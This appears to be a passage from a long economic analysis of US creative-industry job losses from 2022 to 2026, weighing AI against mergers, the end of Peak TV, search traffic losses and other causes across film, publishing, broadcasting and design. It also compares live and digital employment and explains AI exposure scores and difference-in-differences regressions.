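The largest current merger is Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery. It created duplicate posts that put about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide, including about 2,495 in Greater Los Angeles, according to an earlier report that Hall described. Even if all 6,000 were American jobs in film production, they would equal less than 6% of the loss since October 2022, and most of the cuts had not happened when that loss occurred. Some of the cuts might never appear in the film figures, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts corporate head offices separately.

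Mergers probably do more damage by reducing the number of buyers. A producer who could once offer a series to two rival studios can now offer it to only one, and that studio has debts to repay. WarnerMedia and Discovery merged in April 2022, half a year before production employment peaked, so the timing fits the winter drop. But the jobs lost this way would have been on series that nobody ordered, so they can't be separated from the jobs lost to the end of Peak TV, and counting both in full would count many of the same jobs twice.

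Competition from online creators also works through demand, because the watch time that Politano described studios losing eventually reduces how much they commission.

Hiring data suggests that traditional employers take competition from online creators seriously and are changing the skills they look for. Luminate's *The Creator Economy Is Transforming Hollywood Jobs* (2026) draws on a job board for people starting out in entertainment, where 63% of the jobs called for skills associated with online creators, though only 15% were explicitly creator jobs. These figures don't show how many jobs traditional employers cut because their audience left.

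New series also compete with old ones. In the December 2026 essay *Why is pop culture dying?*, Schrecker points out that the most streamed show among adults in the previous year was *Grey's Anatomy*, which began in 2005. A streaming service that can keep its subscribers with two decades of existing episodes has less reason to pay for new ones.

The shift to creators began well over a decade ago, so it can't explain why employment fell so sharply at the end of 2022. It better explains why employment hasn't recovered. It also makes the decline in total work look larger than it is. When viewers switch from cable shows to YouTube channels, some paid work may move out of the payroll data, because many creators and the editors they hire are self-employed.

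### The case for AI since 2024

Job losses attributed to AI should be measured from February 2024, because AI could not have had any real effect before then. In *AI & the Film Industry*, a Duke University blog post on AI's threat to actors and crews, Hannan (2026) correctly notes that production employment fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, but more than half of that fall came before February 2024. The decline from that month is 20%, which is still severe for an industry with no strike or recession to explain it.

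The argument is strongest for postproduction, where software can already do some of the work. Otis College's interviewees gave as examples rotoscoping (tracing a figure frame by frame to cut it out of a shot), removing stunt wires, logging footage and enlarging images. Many junior staff do these tasks, and a supervisor can check the results quickly. Gallup puts the AI exposure of special effects artists and animators at about 0.54 and that of actors at about 0.18. A studio could therefore cut effects staff without changing how it films.

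Studios also have a clear financial motive to replace performers with AI. Hannan points out that an AI performer can't be injured, fall out with the director or damage a film's reputation through a scandal, and the investor Kevin O'Leary argued in October 2025 that AI extras could save productions millions of dollars. Extras are easier to replace than stars because audiences barely look at people in the background. These are reasons to expect job losses, but they don't show how many jobs have already been lost to AI.

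Commercials and other short productions might be an early sign of AI's effect. They don't need to keep a character consistent for 90 minutes, and many clients care more about price than artistry. In Los Angeles, shoot days for commercials barely changed between 2023 and 2024, then fell by 14.5% in 2025, the year AI-generated video became much better. FilmLA's "other" category, which includes photo shoots, music videos, industrial films and online content, was also flat in 2024 and fell by 17.6% in 2025.

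However, the other categories of production in the city fell by about as much. Feature films were down 16.8% in 2025 and television was down 14.7%. AI should have hurt short, cheap work much more than long, expensive work, so similar declines in all four categories look more like the effect of high local costs or tight budgets.

The job losses in the first half of 2026 are better evidence of AI's role, because their timing fits the history of the technology more closely than that of any other stage of the decline. Production employment had fallen by only 4,900 between November 2024 and November 2025. The wider film and sound recording sector then lost about 27,000 jobs, or nearly 8%, between November 2025 and June 2026. These losses came soon after Sora 2 appeared, as AI's ability to imitate film stars was alarming Hollywood.

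The fall in employment may have been smaller than it appears, because the November figure isn't seasonally adjusted and the June figure is. The next benchmark revision could also restore about 10,000 film jobs, more than a third of the apparent fall. Employment then rose by about 6,000 between June and October, while AI video kept improving. Employers may have been using more AI even as they hired, but the recovery makes it harder to argue that AI had started a continuous decline.

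The Animation Guild's *Future Unscripted*, a study by the consultancy CVL Economics, appeared in January 2024. According to DailyAI's *The creative industries undoubtedly face disruption from generative AI*, it predicted that generative AI would disrupt 21% of the nearly 550,000 jobs in film, television and animation by 2026. That is about 115,000 jobs, close to the number that production has lost since its peak, so the forecast can seem to confirm that AI caused the losses.

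The match is mostly a coincidence. A job can be disrupted without disappearing, for instance if an animator spends the day correcting AI drawings. Production employment was already 58,900 below its peak when the forecast came out, so the study could have predicted less than half of the total losses. CVL Economics also worked on the Los Angeles County analysis of November 2026, which attributed the decline in cinema films mainly to producers taking them elsewhere.

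## Why are publishing, broadcasting and design shrinking?

Written publishing has lost jobs since 2022 at about the same rate as before, so most of its decline needs no new explanation. Traditional broadcasting lost many jobs between 2019 and 2022, before generative AI could have been the cause, and its newest losses date mainly from late 2025. The downturn at graphic design firms best fits the arrival of AI, but it amounts to only about 9,000 jobs. AI's largest effect on these sectors is probably indirect, because search engines now answer questions that used to bring readers to publishers' websites.

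### Rates of change before and after 2022

Politano described job losses at newspapers and magazines as a continuation of earlier trends, and those in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design as an "unusual downturn". The table uses annual data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to check both claims, and gives the average change in jobs per year.

| Sector | 2012–2019 | 2019–2022 | 2022–2025 |
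|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | −7.0% | −9.9% | −8.1% |
| Magazines | −4.1% | −6.4% | −4.3% |
| Books | −3.5% | −1.0% | +2.5% |
| All written publishing | −5.6% | −6.5% | −5.2% |
| Broadcasting, without internet services | −0.6% | −4.8% | +0.3% |
| Specialized design | +3.3% | −3.1% | −2.6% (to 2024) |

The claim about publishing holds up. Newspapers lost jobs slightly faster after 2022 than in the 2010s, but more slowly than between 2019 and 2022. Magazines returned to their old rate of decline.

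This Bureau of Labor Statistics series doesn't support the claim about broadcasting. It shows 277,900 jobs in 2019, 240,000 in 2022 and 242,300 in 2025, with most of the fall in the first two years of the pandemic. However, the series excludes streaming services and ends before the 2026 losses.

The design sector was already shrinking when AI image generators appeared. It had 312,900 jobs in 2019, 284,800 in 2022 and 270,200 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. It had also lost almost a fifth of its jobs between 2007 and 2009. Its growth in the 2010s is doubtful, because more than half of it came from a jump of 38,700 jobs in 2018, which may reflect a change in measurement.

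### Newspapers, magazines and books

Newspapers had 459,000 jobs in 2000 and 106,000 in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Employment in print media*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, attributes the decline in print jobs to people reading news online. Readers who switched to a website no longer needed anyone to print or deliver a paper, and advertisers could follow them to companies that employed no journalists.

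Online employers once grew as newspapers shrank. Employment at internet publishers and search portals rose from 67,000 in January 2007 to 206,000 in September 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. There has been no similar growth since 2022. Employment in a narrower category, covering search portals and other information services, fell from 159,200 in June 2022 to 154,900 in September 2026.

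*The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from the newsletter reportearth, puts the year's newspaper losses at 6,900 jobs, or 8%, similar to the 7,300 lost in 2024. Zach Metzger, who runs a local news project at Northwestern University, pointed to closures among small independent papers, which had a difficult year for business. None of the experts reportearth quoted mentioned AI.

Book publishing is the exception, with employment rising by 7.6% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after falling for most of the previous two decades. This growth is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which AI-written books replace human ones, although the revival of book sales through BookTok may have hidden some harm from AI. Publishers' staff numbers are also a poor measure of how authors are faring, because most authors are self-employed.

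Politano puts the loss of publishing jobs at more than 70,000, while Gioino puts it at 40,000. The monthly payroll tables help to explain the difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 310,200 jobs at written publishers in June 2022, and its latest table shows 231,700 in September 2026.

| Publishers | June 2022 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 101,900 | 74,900 | −27,000 |
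| Magazines | 71,800 | 55,300 | −16,500 |
| Books | 56,800 | 54,600 | −2,200 |
| Directories, mailing lists and other | 79,700 | 47,000 | −32,700 |
| All written publishing | 310,200 | 231,700 | −78,500 |

The 2022 figures come from a table the bureau issued in 2023. They aren't seasonally adjusted and predate several revisions, so the changes are approximate, but they support Politano's total much better than the annual series does.

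That series starts from only 269,700 jobs in 2022, even though it includes the self-employed, so it probably covers fewer publishers. Its older industry codes leave out internet publishing. The two sources agree fairly well on newspapers, and most of the gap between them comes from other parts of publishing.

About two-fifths of the payroll loss came from publishers of directories, mailing lists and miscellaneous products such as greeting cards. Although greeting card publishers need artists and writers, publishers of phone directories and mailing lists need very few. Many of the lost publishing jobs Politano counted may therefore have had little to do with creative work.

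Job losses have sped up recently. Written publishers lost 17,600 jobs in the 11 months to September 2026, an annual rate of 7.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Losses accelerated most at magazines, from about 4% a year to about 8%. Software publishers lost only 3,800 jobs over the same months, so they weren't the main reason for the fall in the wider publishing category.

The February 2027 revision may show a milder decline. If the bureau undercounted jobs at written publishers by 3%, as it did in the information sector as a whole, then these publishers lost jobs at about 6% a year over those months, close to the long-run rate. Magazines would still be losing about 7% a year, but they lost jobs almost that fast between 2019 and 2022, before generative AI was in wide use.

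### AI answers in search engines

When someone clicks on an article in Google's search results, the publisher can earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or commissions on products it links to. Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above the links for many American searches. These answers draw on publishers' articles, but a reader satisfied with the answer has no reason to open the articles.

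Suppose a site gets 40% of its visits from search and loses a third of those search visits. Its total visits fall by about 13%, and its advertising income probably falls by a similar amount. The publisher may then lay off reporters even if it doesn't use AI itself.

AI has taken over delivering information to readers, but it still relies on people to gather it. When a reporter loses a job because readers get their news from AI, the reporting may not happen at all. This loss doesn't fit neatly into the definition of displacement as AI doing the work instead, and a study that looked only for newsrooms using AI to write articles would miss it.

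Pew Research Center studied how people respond to Google's AI summaries in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). It examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source inside it in only 1% of visits.

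This was not an experiment, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Google is more likely to show summaries for some searches, particularly full questions. Some of those questions have short factual answers that people could have found on the results page even without a summary.

Visits to news sites from Google search also fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* (Newman, 2026). The American figure may exaggerate the lasting decline, because people were probably looking up more news than usual during the presidential election in November 2024. Changes to how Google ranks websites could also have contributed to the fall.

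Some publishers have linked layoffs to lost traffic. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that the company had to be able to withstand extreme traffic drops outside its control. When the Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026, its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that visits from search had fallen by nearly half in three years. That period began more than a year before AI Overviews became widely available, so AI can't have caused the whole drop. The Post also had other financial problems, and an employer may prefer to blame a technology company for cuts it would have made anyway.

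Google disputes that its AI features have caused a broad loss of traffic to websites. Liz Reid, who runs its search business, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites had been fairly stable over the previous year and that their quality had improved. She argued that reports of large declines often relied on flawed methods or on traffic losses that predated the AI features. Google didn't publish the supporting data. Publishers could also have lost many visits even if total clicks were stable. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing visits while others gained them, as users turned more to forums, videos and podcasts.

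The evidence that AI answers reduce clicks is stronger than the evidence that they have reduced employment. Newspaper jobs fell by about 8% a year in 2024 and 2025, with no sign of a faster decline as search traffic dropped. Magazine jobs fit the AI explanation better, because their losses sped up after search traffic dropped, and magazines publish many recipes, product reviews and how-to articles that an AI answer can summarize.

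Comparing the latest losses with the earlier trend gives a rough estimate of the effect of AI search. At the 2022–2025 rate, written publishers would have lost about 12,000 jobs in the 11 months to September 2026. They lost nearly 6,000 more. AI search could account for much of this excess, but so could a weak advertising market or errors in the data. AI search could also have eliminated jobs without raising the rate of decline, if that rate would otherwise have slowed.

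### Broadcasting and streaming

Streaming is hard to assess because the Bureau of Labor Statistics now groups streaming services with social networks and other media networks. A layoff at a social media company can show up as a loss in "broadcasting and content providers". Only radio and television stations have their own categories.

| Employers | June 2022 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
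| Radio stations | 53,600 | 49,200 | 46,200 |
| Television stations | 67,800 | 63,500 | 59,000 |
| Streaming services, social networks and other media networks | 236,900 | 230,400 | 222,200 |
| All broadcasting and content providers | 358,300 | 342,800 | 327,400 |

The sector lost about as many jobs in the 11 months after October 2025 as in the 40 months before. As with publishing, the June 2022 figures come from the older table, so the earlier loss is less certain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also revised its October 2025 employment figure, originally 335,100, and using the original figure would miss half of the recent decline.

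Politano's remark that losses were accelerating was based partly on preliminary data that overstated the August loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Broadcasting (except Internet)*, with data from early September 2026, showed the sector losing 5,000 jobs in August. The bureau later revised that figure down by half, but then reported a further loss of 3,600 jobs in September.

Pay television has been losing customers for much longer. In Pew surveys, 76% of American adults watched television through cable or satellite in 2015, while 36% subscribed to either in 2025. Cable and satellite companies pay channels a monthly fee for each subscriber, even those who never watch the channel. When a household cancels, all of its channels lose that fee, and a streaming subscription replaces only some of the lost income.

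Cable channels had already cut many jobs before 2022. Cable and other subscription channels had about 74,000 jobs in 2012 and about 48,000 in 2022, calculated by subtracting the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for radio and television broadcasting from the total for traditional broadcasting. The decline in pay television explains a gradual loss of jobs well, but it doesn't explain why the losses sped up in late 2025.

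Advertising has also been moving online for years, which hurts radio and local television in particular. Radio employment has been less stable than Politano's description of broadcasting suggests. It fell by about 27% between 1990 and 2016, according to HispanicAd's *Employment trends in newspaper publishing and other media, 1990–2016* (2016). Radio newsrooms lost 26% of their staff between 2008 and 2020, while television newsroom employment barely changed, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. newsroom employment has fallen 26% since 2008* (2021).

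Broadcasters depend on advertising for jobs as well as income. They employed 18,280 advertising sales agents in 2025, slightly more than the number of radio and television announcers. If a local car dealer moves its advertising from a station to Google or Facebook, the station has less money for its newsroom and less work for its sales staff.

Cuts to public media fit the timing of the recent losses better. In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting over the two years starting that October. This money supported public radio and television stations across the country, and small rural stations often depended on it most.

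But these cuts are too small to explain most of the decline. Broadcasting employees averaged $55.35 an hour and 36 hours a week in July 2026, or a little over $100,000 a year. The lost funding, about $550 million a year, would have paid for roughly 5,000 jobs if stations had spent it all on wages. That is a third of the jobs lost since October 2025. The true share is probably much smaller, because stations also spent the money on programmes and equipment, and donors replaced some of it. Many public stations also belong to universities or state governments, whose employees the bureau counts elsewhere.

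The figures for traditional broadcasting up to 2025 show little sign of AI. Output per hour rose by 7.0% in 2024 and 5.8% in 2025, which could suggest automation. But total hours worked also rose by 3.6% in 2025, so broadcasters were producing more with more labour.

The pattern of losses isn't clear evidence of AI's effect either. Radio and television stations have each lost 13% to 14% of their jobs since June 2022, even though synthetic voices can replace a radio presenter more easily than AI can replace a television crew. Similar losses are more consistent with a shared problem, such as weak advertising. Streaming services and social networks lost about 6% of their jobs, but the data can't separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary cost-cutting.

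### Graphic design

Graphic design firms had 60,800 payroll jobs in June 2022, 61,900 in May 2023 and 50,800 in October 2025. The decline fits the timing of AI well, because image generators became widely available in 2022 and improved quickly over the next three years. Unlike film production, design had no sudden drop before the tools existed.

Graphic design firms lost 9,000 jobs between June 2022 and September 2026, a fall of 15%, while interior design firms gained about 5,000, a rise of 9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics places both in specialized design, and both sell creative work to clients, so a general slump in design spending should have hurt both. AI should hurt graphic design more, because it can produce a finished logo but only a picture of a finished room.

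The comparison is not conclusive, because interior designers depend on housing and office renovation, while graphic designers depend more on advertising and print. Advertising agencies lost about 22,000 jobs (10%) over the same period, and printing companies lost 12%. Those declines would have reduced demand for graphic design even without AI, although AI may also have contributed to the losses at agencies.

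Another complication is that employment at graphic design firms has since stopped falling, and rose by 1,000 jobs between October 2025 and September 2026 even as the tools kept improving. Vertical IQ's *Graphic Design Services*, a market profile, reported a 2.3% fall in the year to July 2026, which implies about 53,000 jobs in July 2025. Both can be right if employment dropped from that level to a low in the autumn of 2025 and then partly recovered.

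Most graphic designers don't work at graphic design firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 265,000 graphic designers across all industries in 2024, including the self-employed. That is about five times the number of payroll jobs at graphic design firms. Even if every job these firms have lost since 2022 had belonged to a designer, the loss would equal about 3% of the occupation.

Design firms have shrunk by about 15% since 2022, but the number of graphic designers had not fallen by that much by 2024. The bureau expects the occupation to grow by 2% between 2024 and 2034, with around 20,000 openings a year, according to Vertical IQ. That growth would add only about 500 jobs a year, so the forecast is a weak reason for optimism. Nearly all of the openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation, and employers could leave those jobs unfilled.

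One explanation for the disagreement is that companies are doing more design work themselves. Canva, an online design service, now lets people create and edit designs inside AI chatbots and automatically applies a company's fonts and colours. A marketing employee can use it to make a poster that the company would once have ordered from a design firm, so the firm loses the commission. The company's own designers may keep their jobs and move to work that is harder to automate, such as designing websites and apps.

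The payroll figures also exclude freelance designers and other self-employed workers. Specialized design had 154,500 payroll jobs in June 2022, but the bureau counted 284,800 jobs that year when it included the self-employed. Nearly half of the sector's jobs were therefore missing from the payroll figures.

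## Does the growth of in-person entertainment point to AI?

The growth of in-person entertainment is only weak evidence that AI has cost creative jobs. Film and live entertainment did diverge after 2022, and the gap remains when measured from a fairer starting date. But live entertainment was mostly returning to its long-run trend, while several problems unrelated to AI hurt film. Live employment also fell in the latest year, when AI tools were most capable.

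### The argument in four steps

Politano made the argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. AI can do much of the work behind a digital product, such as a film, an article or a logo, but little of the work of a live event.
2. Every digital part of the arts has lost jobs since 2022.
3. In-person entertainment has gained jobs over the same period.
4. So AI is probably part of the reason for the digital losses.

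The conclusion is modest, since "part of the reason" could mean 5% or 80%. The less likely the same pattern would have been without AI, the better the premises support the conclusion.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has had a noticeable effect. If digital and live work had a 90% chance of diverging with such an effect and a 10% chance without it, seeing them diverge should raise that estimate to 90%. If they had a 70% chance of diverging without it, the estimate should rise only to 56%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely digital and live work were to diverge without AI.

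### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group affected by the suspected cause and subtract the change in a less affected group over the same period. The second group's change serves as an estimate of how the first group would have changed without the cause.

Gioino reported that film and sound recording lost 120,000 jobs between August 2022 and August 2026, while performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000. The calculation is then:

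(−120,000) − (+67,000) = −187,000

In percentage terms, film fell by 27% and live entertainment grew by about 13%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

The estimated effect is larger than the number of jobs film lost because it also counts jobs that film would otherwise have added. It is very hard to believe that, without AI, film would have grown from about 445,000 jobs to about 512,000 while streaming services were cutting their orders, as the estimate implies.

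The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have followed similar trends without the suspected cause. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe the years since 2022 without AI. Instead, they usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand and whether anything else affected only one of them.

### The years before AI

Live entertainment was growing long before generative AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counted 465,000 employees in performing arts, spectator sports and museums in 1998 and 700,000 in 2019, a rise of about 2% a year. Employment in film and sound recording rose about 0.5% a year, from 392,000 in 1998 (Bureau of Economic Analysis) to 437,800 in 2019 (Plunkett Research). The two sources may not match exactly, but the difference in growth is too large for that to matter much.

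Including the self-employed, jobs in performing arts and spectator sports rose by 11% between 2014 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation*. Film and sound recording jobs grew by about 15% on the same measure. The earlier trends were therefore roughly parallel for all workers, but not for employees alone, and Gioino's figures cover only employees.

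The bigger problem is that the comparison starts in 2022, when film production employment was near its peak and live entertainment and museums were still recovering from the pandemic. In August 2022, film production had 13% more payroll jobs than in February 2020 because of the Peak TV boom. The pandemic had cut employment in live entertainment and museums from 700,000 to 474,000 in 2020, and it averaged 670,000 in 2022, still 4% below its 2019 level.

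Live entertainment and museums had 767,000 employees in 2024. They would have had about 772,000 if they had kept growing at their 1998–2019 rate. Recovery from the pandemic and the earlier trend are therefore enough to explain their rapid growth after 2022, without any effect from AI.

### The comparison from 2019

Starting from 2019 avoids both the film boom and the worst of the pandemic. The table shows the results with and without the self-employed.

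| Measure and period | Film and sound recording | Live entertainment | Gap | Gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs, August 2022 to August 2026 | −27% | +13% | 40 points | 10 points |
| Employees, 2019 to October 2026 | −25% | +11% | 36 points | 5 points |
| All jobs, 2022 to 2025 | −15% | +7% | 22 points | 7 points |
| All jobs, 2019 to 2025 | −13% | +15% | 28 points | 5 points |

The second row includes museums and combines the 2019 figures with the latest payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so it is approximate. The last two rows include the self-employed and use the same source for both industries.

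Film has shrunk well below its 2019 level while live entertainment has grown past its own, and this remaining gap gives Politano's argument some support. But the gap widens by about 5 points a year instead of 7 to 10, and in the payroll data, perhaps 1.5 of those points predate the pandemic.

The consistent series also shows that film jobs began to fall much further behind live jobs around 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, live jobs grew about 5 points more than film jobs. Over the next three years, they grew 22 points more.

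Comparing film with live events can't isolate the effect of AI, because the end of Peak TV, the 2023 strikes and the move of production abroad all hurt film but not live events. Film production lost about 44,000 jobs between August 2022 and January 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, before AI could plausibly have replaced film crews. Those losses equal more than a third of the 120,000 in Gioino's comparison.

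AI may also have affected live entertainment. If people who are tired of generated videos buy more concert tickets, AI caused some of the growth in live work. The live group would then not show what would have happened without AI, and the calculation would overstate the harm to film.

### What counts as live entertainment

The figures for in-person entertainment cover much more than the arts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*, their industry category includes theatre companies and orchestras, but also sports teams, racetracks, event promoters, and the agents and managers of public figures.

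The bureau publishes the number of women in each of these industries and their share of the workforce, from which one can work out approximate totals. In September 2026, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the payroll jobs divided up roughly as follows:

| Industry | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performing arts companies | 146,000 | 144,000 |
| Spectator sports | 191,000 | 183,000 |
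| Promoters, agents and managers | 219,000 | 208,000 |
| Independent artists, writers and performers | 55,500 | 57,300 |

Performing arts companies have only about a quarter of the jobs in in-person entertainment. Sport has more, and many promoters stage sporting events as well as concerts. A baseball team is a poor guide to how a film studio would have done without AI, because the two have different customers, costs and sources of income.

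Many jobs in live entertainment aren't creative. The category employed 32,640 ushers, lobby attendants and ticket takers in 2025, compared with 21,540 musicians and singers, and the live total counts both groups equally. Moving from film to live work can also mean a pay cut. The median producer or director earned $74,240 a year in live entertainment, compared with $104,350 in film and sound recording.

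Museums are a clearer example of in-person culture, and their payrolls have kept growing, from 181,000 jobs in October 2025 to 184,400 in October 2026. But this category also includes zoos, botanical gardens and historical sites, and a gain of 3,400 jobs is too small to support an argument about an industry the size of film.

### The latest year

Politano wrote in late September 2026 that in-person entertainment was "still growing at a healthy pace". That was true over four years but not over the previous 12 months. The government's latest figures at the time, reproduced in Fed Prime Rate's *Jobs Employment Situation AUGUST 2026* (2026), showed that performing arts and spectator sports lost 3.8% of their jobs between August 2025 and August 2026, falling from 607,800 to 584,700. That is not far from film's 5.5% loss.

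Employment in live entertainment was 619,400 in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*. An analyst who looked at the data in May would have seen healthy growth, but the sector then seemed to lose almost 35,000 jobs in the four months after April.

The bureau later raised its August figure by about 5,000 jobs, which makes the decline smaller but does not reverse it. Live entertainment employment fell 2.0% between October 2025 and October 2026, from 605,000 jobs to 592,900. Film and sound recording employment fell 5.6% over the same period. The difference is under 4 percentage points, equivalent to about 13,000 film jobs.

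This fits poorly with the AI explanation. AI video improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, so if AI were causing the difference between the two industries, the gap should have widened. It was much smaller than the average of 10 points a year since August 2022. One year of data, which the bureau will revise again, isn't conclusive, and a separate problem in sport could have lowered the live figures. But a general drop in entertainment spending could also explain the fall in both industries.

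### Independent artists

Independent artists are hard to classify. Wilkins wrote that their employment had "plummeted" and treated them as an exception within the live arts. The bureau places them in the live category, but many of them write, paint or illustrate, and AI can do some of that work.

This could hide some of the harm from AI. If an image generator takes work from an illustrator in this category, live employment falls, and the gap that is supposed to show AI's effect shrinks.

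The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 456,800 independent artists, writers and performers, including the self-employed, in 2022 and 427,400 in 2024. "Plummeted" is too strong a word for this 6% national decline, and the 2024 total was still about a third higher than in 2019.

Between 2019 and 2022, however, independent artists gained about 133,000 jobs while the rest of the live category lost about 69,000. Some of this shift may come from a change in how the bureau sorted performers between industries, so 2022 could be an unreliable starting point here too.

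Payroll data show a sharper fall in Los Angeles, where the number of independent artists dropped 17%, from 16,300 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees* series for the area. California as a whole lost 2,700, the bureau reports, so Los Angeles accounted for essentially all of the state's decline.

AI should have hurt writers and illustrators across California, but the losses were concentrated in Los Angeles, which suggests that the shrinking film industry was the main cause. Many actors, writers and directors are paid through their own companies, which the bureau may count as independent artists. If so, part of Hollywood's decline appears in the figures for in-person entertainment.

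### Cinemas

Cinemas cause the opposite problem, because they need staff and customers in the same building but the bureau counts them with film, on the digital side.

Being in-person is not enough to bring growth. Live entertainment such as concerts and sport regained the jobs it lost in the pandemic and kept growing, but cinemas did not. They had 144,400 jobs in February 2020, 121,200 in August 2022 and 116,900 in February 2026.

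The likely reason is that people can watch a film at home a few weeks after it opens in cinemas, which isn't true of a concert. That difference predates generative AI, which suggests that live work has grown more because audiences will still go out for it than because AI can't do it.

Cinema employment fell by only about 4% between August 2022 and February 2026, while film production lost a third of its jobs. This difference gives some support to the idea that AI is replacing creative work but not in-person work. It fits the end of Peak TV just as well, because most of the cancelled series would never have played in a cinema.

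### Richard Florida's explanation

Florida accepts that AI matters here but draws a more optimistic conclusion. In his interview with Gioino, he called AI "both an enhancing technology and eliminating technology" because he thinks it automates manual and cognitive work but makes social skills more valuable. Gioino presented the growth of live entertainment as an example, and Florida argued that AI gives cities a chance to do what they do best. He expects New York and San Francisco to become more important as a result.

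Employment figures for live entertainment are a poor test of this theory. Employment was growing about 2% a year two decades before ChatGPT, and much of the work is manual. Ushers and stagehands fall into a category that Florida believes AI is automating, so an increase in their numbers would, if anything, be evidence against his view.

Promoters, agents and managers are a better test, because their work is largely persuading people and making deals. Their payroll jobs fell by about 5% between October 2025 and September 2026, a larger drop than at performing arts companies. This decline doesn't fit Florida's theory, though the data are preliminary and cover one year, and AI could still be raising the pay of the agents who remain.

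The claim about cities is easier to check. A shift-share analysis splits a region's job change into parts due to the national economy, the region's mix of industries, and factors particular to the region. If big cities have a growing advantage in creative work, the last part should be positive for them.

A rough test using film gives little sign of this. New York lost about a quarter of its film jobs, close to the national fall of 27% in film and sound recording. Los Angeles County was down about 36% by 2025, somewhat more than the 31% fall in national production employment. Neither comparison is exact, and tax credits affect where studios film, so other creative industries would be a fairer test.

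Pay would be more informative than job counts, since Florida's main claim is that some creative work will become more valuable. The theory would gain support if pay rose faster for art directors and producers who spend their days with clients and crews than for equally skilled people who work alone, especially at companies that use a lot of AI. If both groups lost pay and work at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that social skills protect creative workers from AI.

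## Have the occupations most exposed to AI lost more jobs?

Creative occupations more exposed to AI have not clearly lost more jobs than less exposed ones, at least in data up to 2025. In the economy as a whole, employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of other young workers, and the gap was still growing in mid-2026. The main study of that gap has no separate figure for creative jobs. These comparisons are also a weak test for film, music and illustration, because the usual exposure scores measure what a language model can do.

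### How an exposure score works

The most widely used score comes from a 2024 paper in the journal Science by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They started from O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human reviewers and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified each task by whether a language model could halve the time needed without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores.

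Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time needed for three of them, and a language model with extra software could do the same for another four. The occupation's exposure score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.5, which is about the score for art directors.

Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gave scores for several artistic occupations:

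| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Dancers | 0.04 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |

Writers rank even higher on the economy-wide list than most of these occupations. In *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026) put writers and authors among the most exposed occupations, alongside proofreaders, programmers and mathematicians. He also warned that exposure does not necessarily mean displacement. A composer who can finish a score in half the time might lose half of the work or write twice as much music, depending on how much more music clients want once it is cheaper.

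### Comparing occupations before and after 2022

To test whether exposure predicts job losses, researchers typically combine the scores with employment data in a regression like this one:

ln(Jₒₜ) = aₒ + dₜ + b × (Eₒ × Pₜ) + eₒₜ

- Jₒₜ is the number of jobs in occupation o in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns differences into approximate percentages.
- aₒ is a constant for each occupation, since there are always more graphic designers than choreographers.
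- dₜ is a constant for each year, which absorbs anything that affects every occupation equally, such as a recession.
- Eₒ is the exposure score.
- Pₜ is 0 up to 2022 and 1 afterwards.
- eₒₜ is the part of the change that the other terms don't explain.

The coefficient b measures how the change in employment varies with AI exposure. If b were −0.10, composers' employment would have fallen by about 6% relative to dancers', because their exposure scores differ by 0.66. This method is difference-in-differences with a continuous measure of exposure instead of two groups. In a common variant, the event study, researchers estimate a separate b for each year. If b was already changing before 2022, something other than generative AI was probably causing employment in the occupations to diverge.

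The regression can detect job losses from AI doing a worker's tasks, but its year constants mean it can easily miss losses from AI shrinking the whole industry. For example, if AI-generated clips draw viewers away from television and studios order fewer series, writers, actors and set designers all lose work. The year constant dₜ absorbs that shared loss, and b stays near zero.

### American artists from 2017 to 2024

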